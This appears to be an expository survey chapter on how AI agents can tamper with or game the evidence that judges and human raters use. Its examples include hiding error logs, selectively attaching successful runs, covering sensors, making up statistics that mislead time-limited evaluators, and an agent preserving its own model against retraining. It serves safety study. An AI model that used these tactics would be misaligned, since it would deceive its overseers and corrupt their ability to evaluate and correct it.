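Researchers use "gaming" and "tampering" inconsistently. Everitt and colleagues first exclude gaming from reward tampering, but later describe input tampering as a kind of gaming in which a false input fools the reward function. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) classifies cases by what went wrong in the design. Either the reward is flawed, or the reward is reasonable but a bug in the environment lets the agent bypass the challenge. The paper calls this boundary "necessarily fuzzy" because rewards and environmental constraints specify a task together. For example, the designers could respond to the GPS bug by patching the receiver or by making the reward depend on the odometer too.

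Software agents add another complication because their evidence, tests and sometimes scoring code are all files. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) uses "reward and measurement tampering" for any exploitation of the feedback channel that produces illusory gains. It cites earlier work in which agents disabled assertions (checks that stop a program when something is wrong), leaked test answers, or falsified intermediate metrics. The paper focuses on agents that rewrite their harness, the software that surrounds the model and runs it. Later versions inherit the changes, so a disabled check stays disabled and the damage can accumulate.

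### Cameras, props and missing logs

Turning a shared camera is normally harmless, but a robot would hide every theft if it pointed the camera at the pedestal whenever the diamond was there and at the door whenever it was gone. Both angles are within the intended range, and both images are accurate. Checking the camera's position at any one moment would not reveal the pattern.

Cleaning a dirty lens also changes the relation between the scene and the image, but improves it. Everitt and colleagues' definition doesn't distinguish better evidence from worse, so cleaning is permissible only because designers would presumably include a clean lens in the range they intend. Even this improvement can cause errors, because a frozen judge that learned from hazy images may misread sharp ones.

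Putting a fake diamond on the pedestal counts as tampering even if the agent never goes near the camera, because the image then looks the same whether or not the real diamond is there. Other staged scenes are harder to classify. Suppose a household robot pushes all the clutter into a closet before the owner looks at a photo of the living room. If the owner asked for a clear floor, the robot has done the job and the photo is accurate, but if the owner wanted a tidy home, the photo is misleading. Whether the robot tampered with the evidence depends on which features are relevant to the task, and a vague request doesn't settle that.

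An agent that switches off error logging tampers with the evidence, because it changes how failures show up. If the agent finds logging already off and leaves it off, it has changed nothing and so hasn't tampered under this definition, even though the judge knows just as little about failures.

### Why reports need a different standard

Unlike a camera or a log, a report has no normal way of working to compare it with, because the agent writes it. The report is both one of the agent's actions and evidence about its other actions. Apart from any instructions the agent received, the only link between what happened and what the report states is the agent's habit of reporting, which training on verdicts helped to form.

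Self-evaluation is the extreme case because the model can tamper by writing itself a higher grade, without access to a camera or a file. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* examines training in which a model's assessment of its own work affects its reward. The paper works out formal conditions under which controlling the reward channel is strictly better for the model than working on the task.

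An agent can tamper with evidence without saying anything false. Suppose a coding agent runs 40 tests and 3 fail. The report "37 tests pass" is true, but a reader who expects reports to mention failures will conclude that every test passed. Genuine logs can also mislead the judge. If a program works one time in five and the agent may run it up to ten times, the chance of at least one success is $1-0.8^{10}$, or about 89 percent. The agent can then attach only the log from a successful run.

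One possible standard is a reporting rule, such as "state how many runs you made and give the result of each". With such a rule, designers can work out which report each outcome should produce. This creates an intended relation between outcome and report, so Everitt and colleagues' definition applies again. But the rule covers only the omissions its writers thought of, and an agent that follows it exactly can still choose easy tests.

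Under another standard, a report passes if a reader who takes it at face value ends up with accurate beliefs about what matters to the task. This rules out the selective report, but applying the standard requires a good model of the reader, and an accurate report would fail if a tired reader misunderstood it.

A third option is to compare the report with others the agent could have written while doing the task just as well. The agent fails this test if one of those reports would have given the judge more information.

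### Interference with observations

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) builds a comparison of this kind into a formal model. In a partially observable assistance game, a human and an AI assistant act in the same world, and each may see only part of it. Both receive the same reward, which depends on preferences that only the human knows, so the assistant has to learn them. Because they share a reward, the assistant can't gain at the human's expense. If it still has reason to hide information from her, then hiding information isn't always a sign of bad goals.

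Their definition needs a way of ranking evidence. One signal is at most as informative as another if somebody could produce it from the other without knowing the true state of the world, perhaps by adding random noise. For example, anyone can blur a sharp photo, but nobody can reliably recover the sharp photo from the blurred one. Formally, a signal with distribution $\hat P$ is at most as informative as one with distribution $P$ if there is a possibly random function $F$ such that, for every state $s$,

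$$F(X)\sim \hat P(\cdot\mid s)\quad\text{whenever}\quad X\sim P(\cdot\mid s).$$

An assistant's action interferes with observations if another available action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but would have given the human a strictly more informative signal, whatever she did. The definition requires the same effect because an assistant sometimes has to choose between informing the human and getting the job done.

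Omissions count under this definition. In one example, the assistant tries to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics chips, on a machine where logging is off by default. The installation works half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it didn't. Doing nothing is worth 0. Without a log, running the experiment is worth $0.5\times1-0.5\times2=-0.5$ on average, so she shouldn't run it. With a log, she runs it only after a success and gets 0.5 on average. The best assistant turns logging on, which reveals its own failures. Leaving it off would be interference, even though the assistant didn't turn it off.

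Applied to the cases above, the definition gives some odd results. Cleaning the lens is fine, but leaving it dirty is interference if wiping it has no downside. Pointing the camera at the door usually isn't interference, because neither the view of the door nor the view of the pedestal can be derived from the other, so neither is more informative. Using a fake diamond can also fall outside the definition. Putting it on the pedestal changes the state of the room, so an action that leaves the pedestal empty doesn't have "the same effect". The modeler has to decide whether such props are part of the world or only part of the human's view of it. Everitt and colleagues avoid this problem by restricting their definition to task-relevant features.

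### Why a helpful assistant might interfere

A classic theorem in decision theory holds that a person deciding alone is never worse off for having more information. Emmons and colleagues find three reasons why an assistant that shares a human's goals might still give her less information.

The assistant may know something that it can't tell the human. Suppose she asks for a list of ten CUDA versions. Only some are available, and only some of those work with her other software. The assistant knows which ones work, but it can only hide versions from the list. Of its $2^{10}=1{,}024$ options, only hiding nothing avoids interference. The best choice is to hide the incompatible versions, so that she picks one that works.

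If the human knows that the assistant hides exactly the incompatible versions, she learns more from the shortened list than she would have from the full one. Emmons and colleagues therefore add a second definition of interference, which compares whole policies (the assistant's rules for acting on what it sees) and assumes that the human knows the policy. They prove that there is always an optimal solution without interference in this sense. Similarly, a judge who knows when the robot faces the door can infer from a picture of the door that the diamond is gone.

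Emmons and colleagues prove that a human who knows the assistant's policy and how the game works can form calibrated beliefs even when the assistant interferes. They prefer the word "interference" to "deception" because she becomes less certain but her probabilities remain accurate. The frozen judge in the vault lacks this knowledge. A judge who knew that the system always covers the lens would disregard the image.

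An assistant may also interfere to learn what the human wants. In another example, a user chooses between two computers on a shared cluster. She cares a lot about whether a machine is built for graphics chips or for ordinary processors, and a little about the processor's brand. If both machines have ordinary processors, her choice shows only which brand she prefers. For her benefit, the assistant can falsely label one of them as a graphics machine, watch which she picks, and use what it learns to schedule a later job for her. Emmons and colleagues consider having the assistant ask her instead, but they have in mind assistants that make many decisions, where constant questions would be a burden.

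The last reason is that people make mistakes. Emmons and colleagues use a standard model, Boltzmann rationality, in which the chance of picking an option is proportional to $\exp(\beta\times\text{value})$, and a higher $\beta$ means fewer errors. The human has to choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. A long manual page tells her which is better and by how much, whereas a short summary tells her only which is better. With $\beta=1$, the results are:

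| What she reads | How she sees the choice | Chance she picks the better setting | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, large gap | 7 against 0 | 99.9% | 6.99 |
| Manual, small gap | 1 against 0 | 73% | 0.73 |
| Summary | 4 against 0 | 98% | 3.93 |

The manual averages 3.86 over its two cases, slightly less than the summary. The extra detail sometimes makes the choice look unimportant to the human, and she gets careless. A human whose choices are nearly random does better with the manual, because in this model the detail always helps her when $\beta$ is small enough. The result depends on a formula for human error, and Emmons and colleagues leave tests with real people to future work.

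These reasons disappear under different conditions. There is an optimal solution in which the assistant never takes an interfering action if it has no private information, or if it can tell the human everything it knows through a channel without cost or limit. The assistant doesn't need to probe her preferences if she plays optimally, perhaps by using her choice between the machines as a code, or if both can send messages freely. Messages in either direction don't remove the third reason, because the choice between manual and summary involves no private information on either side. Emmons and colleagues don't expect communication to remove every reason to interfere in practice, because reading takes time and people and assistants sometimes misunderstand each other.

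### What hiding information costs

Emmons and colleagues measured the trade-off in a simulated shopping game. Each of five products has a value equal to the sum of two numbers drawn at random between 0 and 1. The human sees the first number for every product, and the assistant sees the second for some of them. The assistant hides a fixed number of products, and the human chooses among the rest using only the numbers she sees. The assistant does best to hide the products with the lowest second numbers, counting any it can't see as 0.5.

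The extreme cases of this game are simple enough to solve exactly. The table gives the average value of the chosen product. A careful human here always picks the visible product with the highest first number, and a careless one picks at random.

| Products hidden | Assistant sees no second numbers, careful human | Assistant sees all of them, careful human | Assistant sees all of them, careless human |
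|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.38 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.42 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 1.42 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

An assistant with no information to add only does harm by hiding products. A well-informed one helps a careful human by hiding two or three, but if it hides four, it makes the choice for her and her knowledge goes unused. With a careless human, it should hide as many as it can. The simulations, with 30,000 trials per setting, show the same pattern. Even when the assistant saw only two of the second numbers, it did best to take over the choice from a human who chose almost at random.

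Interference in this sense therefore covers a lot of ordinary help, including any summary that leaves something out when the assistant could just as easily have provided the full text. Emmons and colleagues suggest that assistants could tell users when they are interfering and let them override it. They also list flaws in the definition that they consider minor. The definition ignores what the human has seen before, so hiding a fact she already knows can count as interference, and replacing useful news with a fact she already knows may not.

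### Asking why the evidence looks as it does

In their report on the SmartVault, Christiano and colleagues take a less formal approach and ask why the evidence looks the way it does. Someone who watches a video of people living normal lives assumes a simple history, in which the people were safe and working sensors recorded them. The same video could have other histories. For example, the data might not come from the camera, the camera might point at a moving picture, or the people on screen might be automata or actors. They want an AI system's answers to distinguish the ordinary history from all of these. The system needn't explain the alternative, and they would even accept "it just happened by chance", provided it doesn't claim that everything was normal.

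This standard deliberately covers only questions that people already understand and that would have a clear answer for anyone who knew the facts. For example, a person may look the same on camera today as yesterday because nothing happened to them, or because somebody kidnapped them and put a doppelganger in their place. A chair that looks the same at 7:05 and 7:06 may have stood there all along, or somebody may have swapped it for an identical one. If somebody replaced it piece by piece, philosophers can argue about whether it is still the same chair, but it would be plainly wrong to say that it looks the same because nothing happened to it.

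In each of the abnormal cases, somebody worked to make things look normal. A moving picture could show anything, and it shows people going about their day only because someone made sure it would. Asking "why does the judge see this?" also reveals the tampering in the cases of the photograph over the lens, the fake diamond and the log that an agent picked out of ten attempts, because an honest answer would mention what the agent did. Getting an honest answer is a separate, hard problem.

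Sometimes an object's history has to be traced further back. Suppose an AI system must put a strawberry on a plate. If it assembles one from scratch, it may be unclear which arrangements of atoms count as a strawberry. Christiano and colleagues would ask where the object came from. If it came from a strawberry plant, they would ask where the plant came from, and so on until they reach a plant that existed before the system did anything unusual. A strawberry made by some unfamiliar process can't be traced back to such a plant, so people can notice that something odd has happened without defining what a strawberry is.

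This standard has a gap, which Christiano and colleagues acknowledge. If Bob picks a random number from 1 to 10 and says 7, people don't expect any explanation beyond chance, so "randomness" is an acceptable answer even if tiny machines in his brain made him say it. If machines had replaced his memory and made him say that Paris is the capital of France, "he learned it in school" would not be acceptable, because people have a model of how someone comes to know that. So a clever plan can pass as noise if it works through something that people have no model of. The system would still have to reveal that everyone in a happy video was dead, but not that somebody had subtly influenced a decision.

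Christiano and colleagues give the example of a ten-second advertisement that a brilliant marketer has chosen so that, five years later, the viewer devotes their life to making paperclips. The viewer never finds anything wrong with their own reasoning. Christiano and colleagues would compare this viewer with versions of the same person who might have seen other advertisements, ones the viewer would have considered just as good beforehand, rather than try to detect the manipulation itself. Almost none of those other versions value paperclips, so the one who does is an outlier whose opinion should carry little weight. This works because such manipulation is rare unless someone carefully selects for it.

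Some rare conditions are good, however. Christiano and colleagues imagine that people slowly lose their minds in most atmospheres and stay sane only in the one they evolved in. Averaging over all possible atmospheres would treat sanity as the outlier, so they suggest giving extra weight to conditions close to those that people are adapted to. The comparison also requires the AI system to predict what would have happened in many hypothetical situations, including ones in which an adversary acted differently, and they aren't sure it could. They describe the approach as their current best guess.

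## Learning a judge from people who see only part of what happened

People who rate an agent's evidence have to guess what produced it, usually without noticing. Someone who sees a diamond in the vault's camera image assumes the camera recorded a real diamond, so their score reflects how much they like what they think happened. A model trained on such scores learns the guess along with the preference, even if it predicts every score perfectly.

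Collecting more ratings only makes the reward model copy the raters' judgments more exactly. Giving the model more information than the raters had doesn't help either. Suppose people rate a coding agent by its log, while the reward model reads the log and every file on the machine. The files may show a failure that the agent kept out of the log. But the raters scored the work as if the failure hadn't happened, and training pushes the model to match their scores.

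### The return that training maximizes

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what an agent learns from a rater who sees only part of what happened. In its model, the agent passes through a sequence of states $\vec s$, such as everything that happens on a computer during an installation. The return $G(\vec s)$ is the true total reward of that sequence to the rater. The rater sees only a sequence of observations $\vec o$ and forms a belief $B(\vec s\mid\vec o)$, which gives a probability to each sequence of states that might lie behind the observations. The rater estimates the return by averaging $G$ over that belief, and the chance of preferring one set of observations to another depends on the difference between their estimated returns.

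Ordinary training on human feedback ignores this step and treats the rater as someone who saw the states. If the states fully determine the observations $\vec O(\vec s)$, then with unlimited comparisons the algorithm recovers the following function, up to a constant:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s)=\mathbb{E}_{\vec s'\sim B(\cdot\mid\vec O(\vec s))}\big[G(\vec s')\big]$$

$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s)$ is the value the rater would put on $\vec s$ after seeing only its observations. The designers want a policy $\pi$ with a high average return $J(\pi)$, but training selects one with a high average $G_{\text{obs}}$, written $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$. Lang and colleagues extend this result to direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

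### Hiding error messages

In their main example, an assistant installs a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA. The rater reads only the log. Installing the driver earns 1 point, installing CUDA earns another 10, and a failed CUDA installation loses 5. The assistant can also run the installation with an instruction that discards error messages. A failure hidden this way loses another $r$ points, because the rater dislikes concealment. With $r=1$, the totals are 11 for a success, 1 for stopping after the driver, −4 for a logged failure and −5 for a hidden one.

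A log that confirms the driver and then goes silent has two explanations. Either the assistant stopped there, or it tried to install CUDA and hid the failure. A rater who finds these equally likely values the silent log at $0.5\times1+0.5\times(-5)=-2$. That is a bad score, but it beats the −4 for a log with an error message in it. If CUDA installs successfully half the time, the averages are:

| What the assistant does after installing the driver | True value | Value to the rater |
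|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and discards errors | 3 | 4.5 |

Trying CUDA with normal logging is best for the rater, but training selects the assistant that discards errors.

Suspicion protects the rater only if it is strong. Let $p_H$ be the probability that the rater assigns to a hidden failure on seeing a silent log. The silent log is worth $1-6p_H$ to the rater, which is better than −4 whenever $p_H$ is below 5/6. A rater who thinks silence is four times as likely to mean a hidden failure as an idle assistant would still reward hiding. If the rater's penalty for concealment is $r$, the threshold is $5/(5+r)$, so a penalty of 5 lowers it to one half. With no penalty ($r=0$), the rater rewards hiding unless certain that a failure was hidden.

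Lang and colleagues checked this in a simulation by fitting a reward function to a simulated rater's choices and computing the best policy for it. The policy switched from hiding to normal logging exactly where the formula predicts. The test confirms the algebra in a tiny environment with no language model or human raters.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

A rater can overestimate or underestimate what a sequence is worth. Writing $\bar E^+(\pi)$ for the average overestimate under a policy and $\bar E^-(\pi)$ for the average underestimate, Lang and colleagues define two failures relative to a reference policy, here the one that is really best for the rater:

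- A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it has a higher $\bar E^+$ and a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ than the reference. It looks better, and the rater is more often too optimistic.
- A policy shows *overjustification* if it has a lower $\bar E^-$ and a lower $J$ than the reference. The rater is less often too pessimistic, but the agent has given up real value to achieve this.

Neither definition depends on what the agent intends. The paper's example of overjustification is a doctoral student who meets with an adviser for one hour a week. The student could summarize last week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest of the hour to plan, but instead spends all of it proving how much work got done.

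Their theorem states that when the observations follow from the states without randomness, a policy that is optimal for $J_{\text{obs}}$ but not for $J$ must show at least one of these failures, compared with a truly optimal policy that training would reject. The reason is simple arithmetic, because the two errors account for the whole gap between appearance and reality:

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)-J(\pi)=\bar E^+(\pi)-\bar E^-(\pi)$$

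The trained policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ than the truly optimal one and a lower $J$, so its gap, $J_{\text{obs}}-J$, is larger. A larger gap requires more overestimation, less underestimation or both. In the CUDA example, the policy that discards errors has a gap of $4.5-3=1.5$, which is all overestimation.

Overjustification appears in the same example if CUDA succeeds only one time in ten and the rater is very suspicious, with $p_H=0.9$. The best policy is then to stop after installing the driver, which is worth 1. But a silent log makes the rater suspect hidden failures, so the rater estimates the value of stopping at −4.4. The rater correctly estimates that trying CUDA with normal logging is worth −2.5, and puts trying it with errors discarded at −2.86. Training therefore selects an assistant that attempts an almost hopeless installation with normal logging, because the log shows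 the rater that it isn't hiding a failure. Lang and colleagues prove that whenever CUDA has some chance of success, but less than one in three, ordinary training can't produce the best policy, however trusting or suspicious the rater is.

In a second example, missing output can mean success instead of failure. The assistant installs Python and can then install NumPy, a Python package for numerical work, with a default setting that logs only errors. A success adds 5 and a failure subtracts 1. A detailed setting also logs successes, but the rater doesn't want to read the long output, so a success adds only 4. With a 50 percent chance of success, the default setting is best, adding 2 on average.

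If the rater thinks a silent log means success nine times in ten, the rater values silence at 4.5, and the assistant does best by not installing NumPy. If the rater thinks it means success only one time in ten, the rater values silence at 0.5, and the assistant does best by using the detailed log, which the rater correctly values at 1.5. The best choice switches when the rater puts the chance of success at 30 percent. Training never leads to the default setting, whatever the rater believes, because doing nothing produces the same log as a quiet success and never produces an error message.

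These examples also show that deceptive inflation is broader than observation tampering. Discarding error messages is tampering, as is switching off error logging. The assistant that skips NumPy leaves the log working as the designers intended and benefits from a mistaken belief it did not cause. Software that logged every error regardless of the assistant's instructions would stop the assistant that discards error messages but not the one that skips NumPy.

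Lang and colleagues assume that raters calculate expected values from a definite belief. They call this assumption optimistic and expect real raters to cause problems at least as bad. They also assume that observations depend only on the state of the environment, which leaves out cases where the agent tells the rater something directly. Their example of such a case is a system that manages someone's money and assures them that it is growing when it isn't.

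### Correcting for what the raters believed

Ratings would be much more useful if the designer knew what the raters believed. The raters who approved the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object thought they were seeing a grasp. A learner given this information can credit their approval to grasping and not to the hand's actual position.

Lang and colleagues formalize the correction by having the learner look for a return function that, given the raters' beliefs, would have produced their choices. Sometimes only one function fits, up to an additive constant. In the NumPy example, the raters' choices between logs that each have only one explanation determine the value of skipping the installation. If skipping adds 0 and the raters value silence at 4.5 because they think it means success 90 percent of the time, then a quiet success must be worth $4.5/0.9=5$.

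In the CUDA example, many return functions fit the ratings. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was discarding errors, so the ratings determine only the average value of these two cases. If the raters think the cases equally likely, true values of 11 and 11 fit the ratings, but so do 31 for success with errors discarded and −9 for success with normal logging. An agent trained on the second pair would have a strong reason to discard errors. In general, adding to the return any function that averages to zero under the raters' belief for every possible observation changes none of their choices. Lang and colleagues call this remaining freedom the ambiguity, and collecting more ratings does not reduce it.

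They compared the two kinds of training in four settings of these examples. Ordinary training picked the wrong policy each time, while training that accounted for beliefs found the best policy in three. In the fourth, a return function like the bad pair above fitted the ratings, and the assistant kept hiding errors. Ambiguity also remained in one of the three successes, and they attribute that success to luck. In another example they give, some return functions that fit the ratings lead to even worse policies than ordinary training does.

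The correction also requires specifying the raters' beliefs, which may differ between raters. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, small mistakes in the assumed beliefs cause only small mistakes in the return. But a person reading a log doesn't assign probabilities to every possible history of the computer, so they don't have the kind of belief the theory uses.

### Beliefs about features

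Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, replace histories with features, the general properties that people care about. Each piece of behavior has a true amount of every feature, and the rater, on seeing the evidence, believes in some possibly different amount. If $R(\omega)$ is how much the rater likes feature $\omega$, the true value of a behavior $\xi$ and the rating of an observation $o$ are

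$$G(\xi)=\sum_\omega \lambda_\omega(\xi)\,R(\omega),\qquad G_{\mathcal O}(o)=\sum_\omega \epsilon_\omega(o)\,R(\omega)$$

where $\lambda$ stands for the true amounts and $\epsilon$ for the believed ones. The learner knows the ratings and has to find $R$. This always works if the beliefs are varied enough that every true combination of features is a weighted sum of believed combinations.

In one of their examples, raters judge four programs on security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One program has a vulnerability that the raters miss. Because they never believe they are looking at a vulnerability, their ratings contain no information about how much they mind one. A reward function that gives a bonus for vulnerabilities therefore fits the ratings as well as the correct one.

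Adding a fifth program, with a vulnerability that the raters do notice, solves the problem, even though they still miss the other one. In an invented example, validity adds 2 to a program's score and a vulnerability subtracts 5. The raters give −3 to the program whose flaw they notice and 2 to an otherwise identical program whose flaw they miss. A learner that ignores the raters' beliefs treats the two programs as equivalent and scores both somewhere in between. A learner that accounts for what the raters overlooked infers that validity is worth 2 and a vulnerability −5, and can then lower the second program's score to −3.

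Assumptions about raters' preferences can also make up for what the raters can't see. Lang and Forré modeled a hand and a button on a two-by-two grid that the rater views from below, so that any movement and its vertical mirror image look the same. The ratings are then consistent with a reward function that rewards pressing in one wrong position and penalizes pressing in the mirrored one. This ambiguity disappears if the learner assumes that raters don't care about the scene's orientation.

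Designers don't have a list of the features that raters use, but Lang and Forré show that they may not need one. A richer set of features is enough if a linear formula can translate it into both the raters' features and the raters' beliefs, although a richer set can leave more ambiguity. Lang and Forré suggest building this set from the internal representations of a large pretrained model, because researchers have found that linear maps can extract many human-readable concepts from such representations. Their paper contains no experiments to test this proposal.

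Even if the correction succeeded completely, training an agent would still be difficult, because the corrected reward function assigns values to what really happened, and someone has to supply that information. In the simulated installations, the software can report whether CUDA failed. In the vault, the owners would learn that a missing diamond is worth 0, which they already knew, but would still have only the image to judge whether it is missing. Lang and colleagues suggest letting raters question the trained system about the parts they can't see, which they compare to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

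### Raters who run out of time

Raters can also miss things in a complete record if they have too little time or skill to check it, and their ratings then depend on their beliefs in the same way. The best-known experiment on such raters, by Wen and colleagues in 2024, used two models with 7 billion parameters each, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder, which are far weaker than current systems.

In the question-answering task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its choice. Thirty-five native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right and could consult the passage. Wen and colleagues trained the model against two different reward models. One was trained on judgments people made of arguments on this type of task without a time limit,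 and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website whose users compare answers from different chatbots. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience judged programs and could write and run their own tests. The reward was based on the two easy tests described earlier. Each task used 250 questions, and the evaluators didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

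| Training reward | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs they accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward model, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. They used the full three minutes on questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier ones (558 seconds against 540), so lack of effort doesn't explain the result. Error rates rose for 71 to 90 percent of the evaluators, depending on the setup, not just for a few gullible people.

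The evaluators' comments suggest how the trained model's outputs misled them. It made up statistics and quotations that sounded more convincing than the earlier model's, and it stuck to one answer where the earlier model sometimes argued for both. Its programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the evaluators gave up on reading them and relied on a few simple tests. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8 percent of the full set. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 percent, but its errors were much easier to catch.

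Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for correct answers alone. Wrong outputs from these models were much less misleading than those from models trained with the imperfect rewards, which suggests that the imperfect rewards caused the misleading behavior. The code review by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll weakens that conclusion. The evaluators did make these mistakes on these outputs, but if bugs in the training produced much of the misleading behavior, the table doesn't show what an ordinary training run would produce.

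Later evidence on the question is only indirect. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) measured how often models fake compliance with harmful requests by giving answers that only look like what was asked for. Among six public models, those trained on preference comparisons faked compliance slightly less often than those trained only to imitate examples, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.44). This is weak evidence against the idea that training on preferences generally makes models deceptive. The sample is small, and faking compliance is a different behavior from winning approval for wrong work.

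*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) studies models with 8 to 72 billion parameters and still treats the 2024 experiment as the closest earlier result. It also describes work on a much larger model whose reasoning during training showed signs of flattering the grader in 27 percent of episodes. An automated audit still found that model about as well aligned overall as before the training. If these findings hold up, playing to the grader still occurs in stronger models, and standard checks can miss it.

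### What freezing the judge does to these failures

The rewards in the 2024 experiment were all fixed before training, and the evaluators had no earlier contact with the trained model. The model still misled them, as the theory would predict. A frozen judge still reflects the raters' mistaken beliefs, so deceptive inflation and overjustification remain, along with any ambiguity in the ratings.

Freezing the judge also fixes how suspicious it is. In Lang and colleagues' account, a rational rater forms beliefs starting from a view of which policies the agent is likely to follow. Raters who have only worked with an early assistant that never discarded errors would be right to conclude from a silent log that the assistant had stopped, and they would value silence at 1. A judge frozen at that point keeps valuing silence at 1 even if the assistant later learns to discard errors. If CUDA installs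 half the time, an assistant that discards errors then looks worth 6 on average, while one that logs normally looks worth 3.5.

Live raters could find out that the assistant hides failures. Lang and colleagues show that $J_{\text{obs}}$ equals $J$ when the rater reasons perfectly and knows the agent's policy, so the problem goes away in that ideal case. Such a rater would know that silence from this assistant always means a hidden failure and would value it at −5, below a logged failure.

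But live beliefs can also move in the agent's favor. If raters start out suspicious, with $p_H=0.9$, normal logging is the agent's better choice. After months of honest logs, their suspicion might drop to 0.5, and discarding errors would then be the better choice. An agent that plans far enough ahead therefore has a reason to log honestly until raters trust it, then start discarding errors. It gains nothing by doing this with a frozen judge, whose suspicion stays at 0.9.

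Whether freezing helps in this example therefore depends on how suspicious the raters were when they gave their ratings. If their suspicion was above 5/6, a frozen judge keeps the assistant logging its errors, but below that it rewards hiding them for as long as it is in use. A suspicious frozen judge also has a drawback, because a record of good work never makes it less suspicious. In the NumPy example, an assistant whose judge began with little trust in silence would keep producing long logs that nobody wants to read.

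## Designs that remove the reason to fake evidence

A judge's suspicion deters an agent from faking evidence only if it is strong enough. Some training designs try to make faking pointless even when the judge would never notice it. They have to deal with the path from the agent's action, through the observation function and the evidence, to the verdict.

The vault is a convenient test. A design passes if it scores guarding the diamond higher than covering the lens with a picture. In the invented numbers used earlier, guarding wins approval 80 percent of the time and covering the lens wins it 99 percent of the time. An unguarded diamond survives 30 percent of the time.

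### Scoring the whole record

Everitt and colleagues first consider a judge that scores everything the agent has seen and done so far instead of only the latest observation:

$$R_t = R(O_1,A_1,\dots,O_t,A_t;\Theta^R_t)$$

This design keeps every existing arrow and adds one from each action directly to the verdict, so the judge can take back whatever a tampering action gained. In the grid world with the taped lens, the agent's view may be full of diamonds, but the record also contains its visits to the square that supplies the fakes.

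The paper's seventh claim is that if some deterministic policy can reliably do a task, there is a history-based reward function for that task that avoids the tampering problem. A deterministic policy is a fixed rule that picks one action for each possible history. Because the history shows whether the agent has followed the good policy so far, the function can give reward only while the agent keeps to it. In the grid world, it would reward one step up, then steps to the right, then stopping.

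This is of little practical use, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, because anyone who can write down the good policy can install it without training an agent. A useful reward function would reward success by any route, including ones the designers never considered. In the grid world, designers could subtract the fake diamonds from the count only if they knew about the fake-diamond square. Otherwise, they would reward the fakes.

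In the vault, the judge would see the commands to the machinery along with the images. It would have to notice the command that slides a screen in front of the lens among many commands that the owners can't understand. The judge rejects the image if it spots that command, and otherwise still approves it 99 percent of the time.

A history-based reward function also can't penalize an agent that has replaced it. Everitt and colleagues therefore suggest combining history-based rewards with a design that protects the reward function, such as current-RF optimization.

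### Scoring what the agent believes

An agent that plans needs a model that predicts what it will observe. Such a model often keeps a running summary of the history, the belief state $B_t$, which can be a list of probabilities for the possible states of the world or the internal state of a neural network. Everitt and colleagues credit Hibbard (2012) with the idea of giving the reward function this summary instead of the observations, so that $R_t = R(B_t;\Theta^R)$.

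This design removes the arrow from evidence to verdict, so observations affect the reward only by changing what the agent believes. A picture the agent put up itself shouldn't change its beliefs about the diamond. The vault's own estimate is 30 percent if it covers the lens and 80 percent if it guards the diamond, so guarding gets a higher reward.

Different models can encode the same belief differently. One might represent 90 percent confidence that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2 as (0.9, 0.1), while another represents it as (0.1, 0.9). If the agent switches from one model to the other, a reward function based on these numbers will encourage the opposite behavior, even though the world hasn't changed. Further training or the agent itself could cause such a switch.

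The paper's eighth claim is that an agent that plans around the coming change may therefore have an instrumental goal to preserve its present model. This could put it at odds with developers who want to keep training the model. The ninth claim is that an agent has no instrumental goal to influence its future models if it plans as though its later actions will follow its present model. Both claims assume that the reward function is fixed and that the predictive model is private, meaning that the model and its beliefs don't directly affect the outside world.

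Even then, the design solves the tampering problem only if the reward function correctly determines from the agent's beliefs whether the agent has done the task. Otherwise, the agent can score well by entering belief states that the reward function wrongly counts as success. Everitt and colleagues think the beliefs are readable at least in principle, because the agent has no reason to tamper with the model that encodes them. Reading them in practice is a separate research problem.

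The evidence also has to reveal the truth sometimes. Learning to predict images requires a model to track the diamond only if some possible future image depends on it. In the grid world, adding a fifth fake clears the lens, so later images still depend on the real diamond's position. But if the vault could permanently glue its picture over the lens and no other sensor registered the diamond, its model could predict every image perfectly without representing the diamond.

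How the judge turns a belief into a score also matters. Suppose the vault has guarded the diamond and is 80 percent confident that the diamond is safe. It can now choose whether to look at the pedestal, which would settle the question.

| Judge's rule | Average score without looking | Average score after looking |
|---|---|---|
| The score is the probability that the diamond is safe | 0.80 | 0.80 |
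| The score is 1 if that probability is above 50%, otherwise 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| The score is 1 if that probability is above 95%, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.80 |

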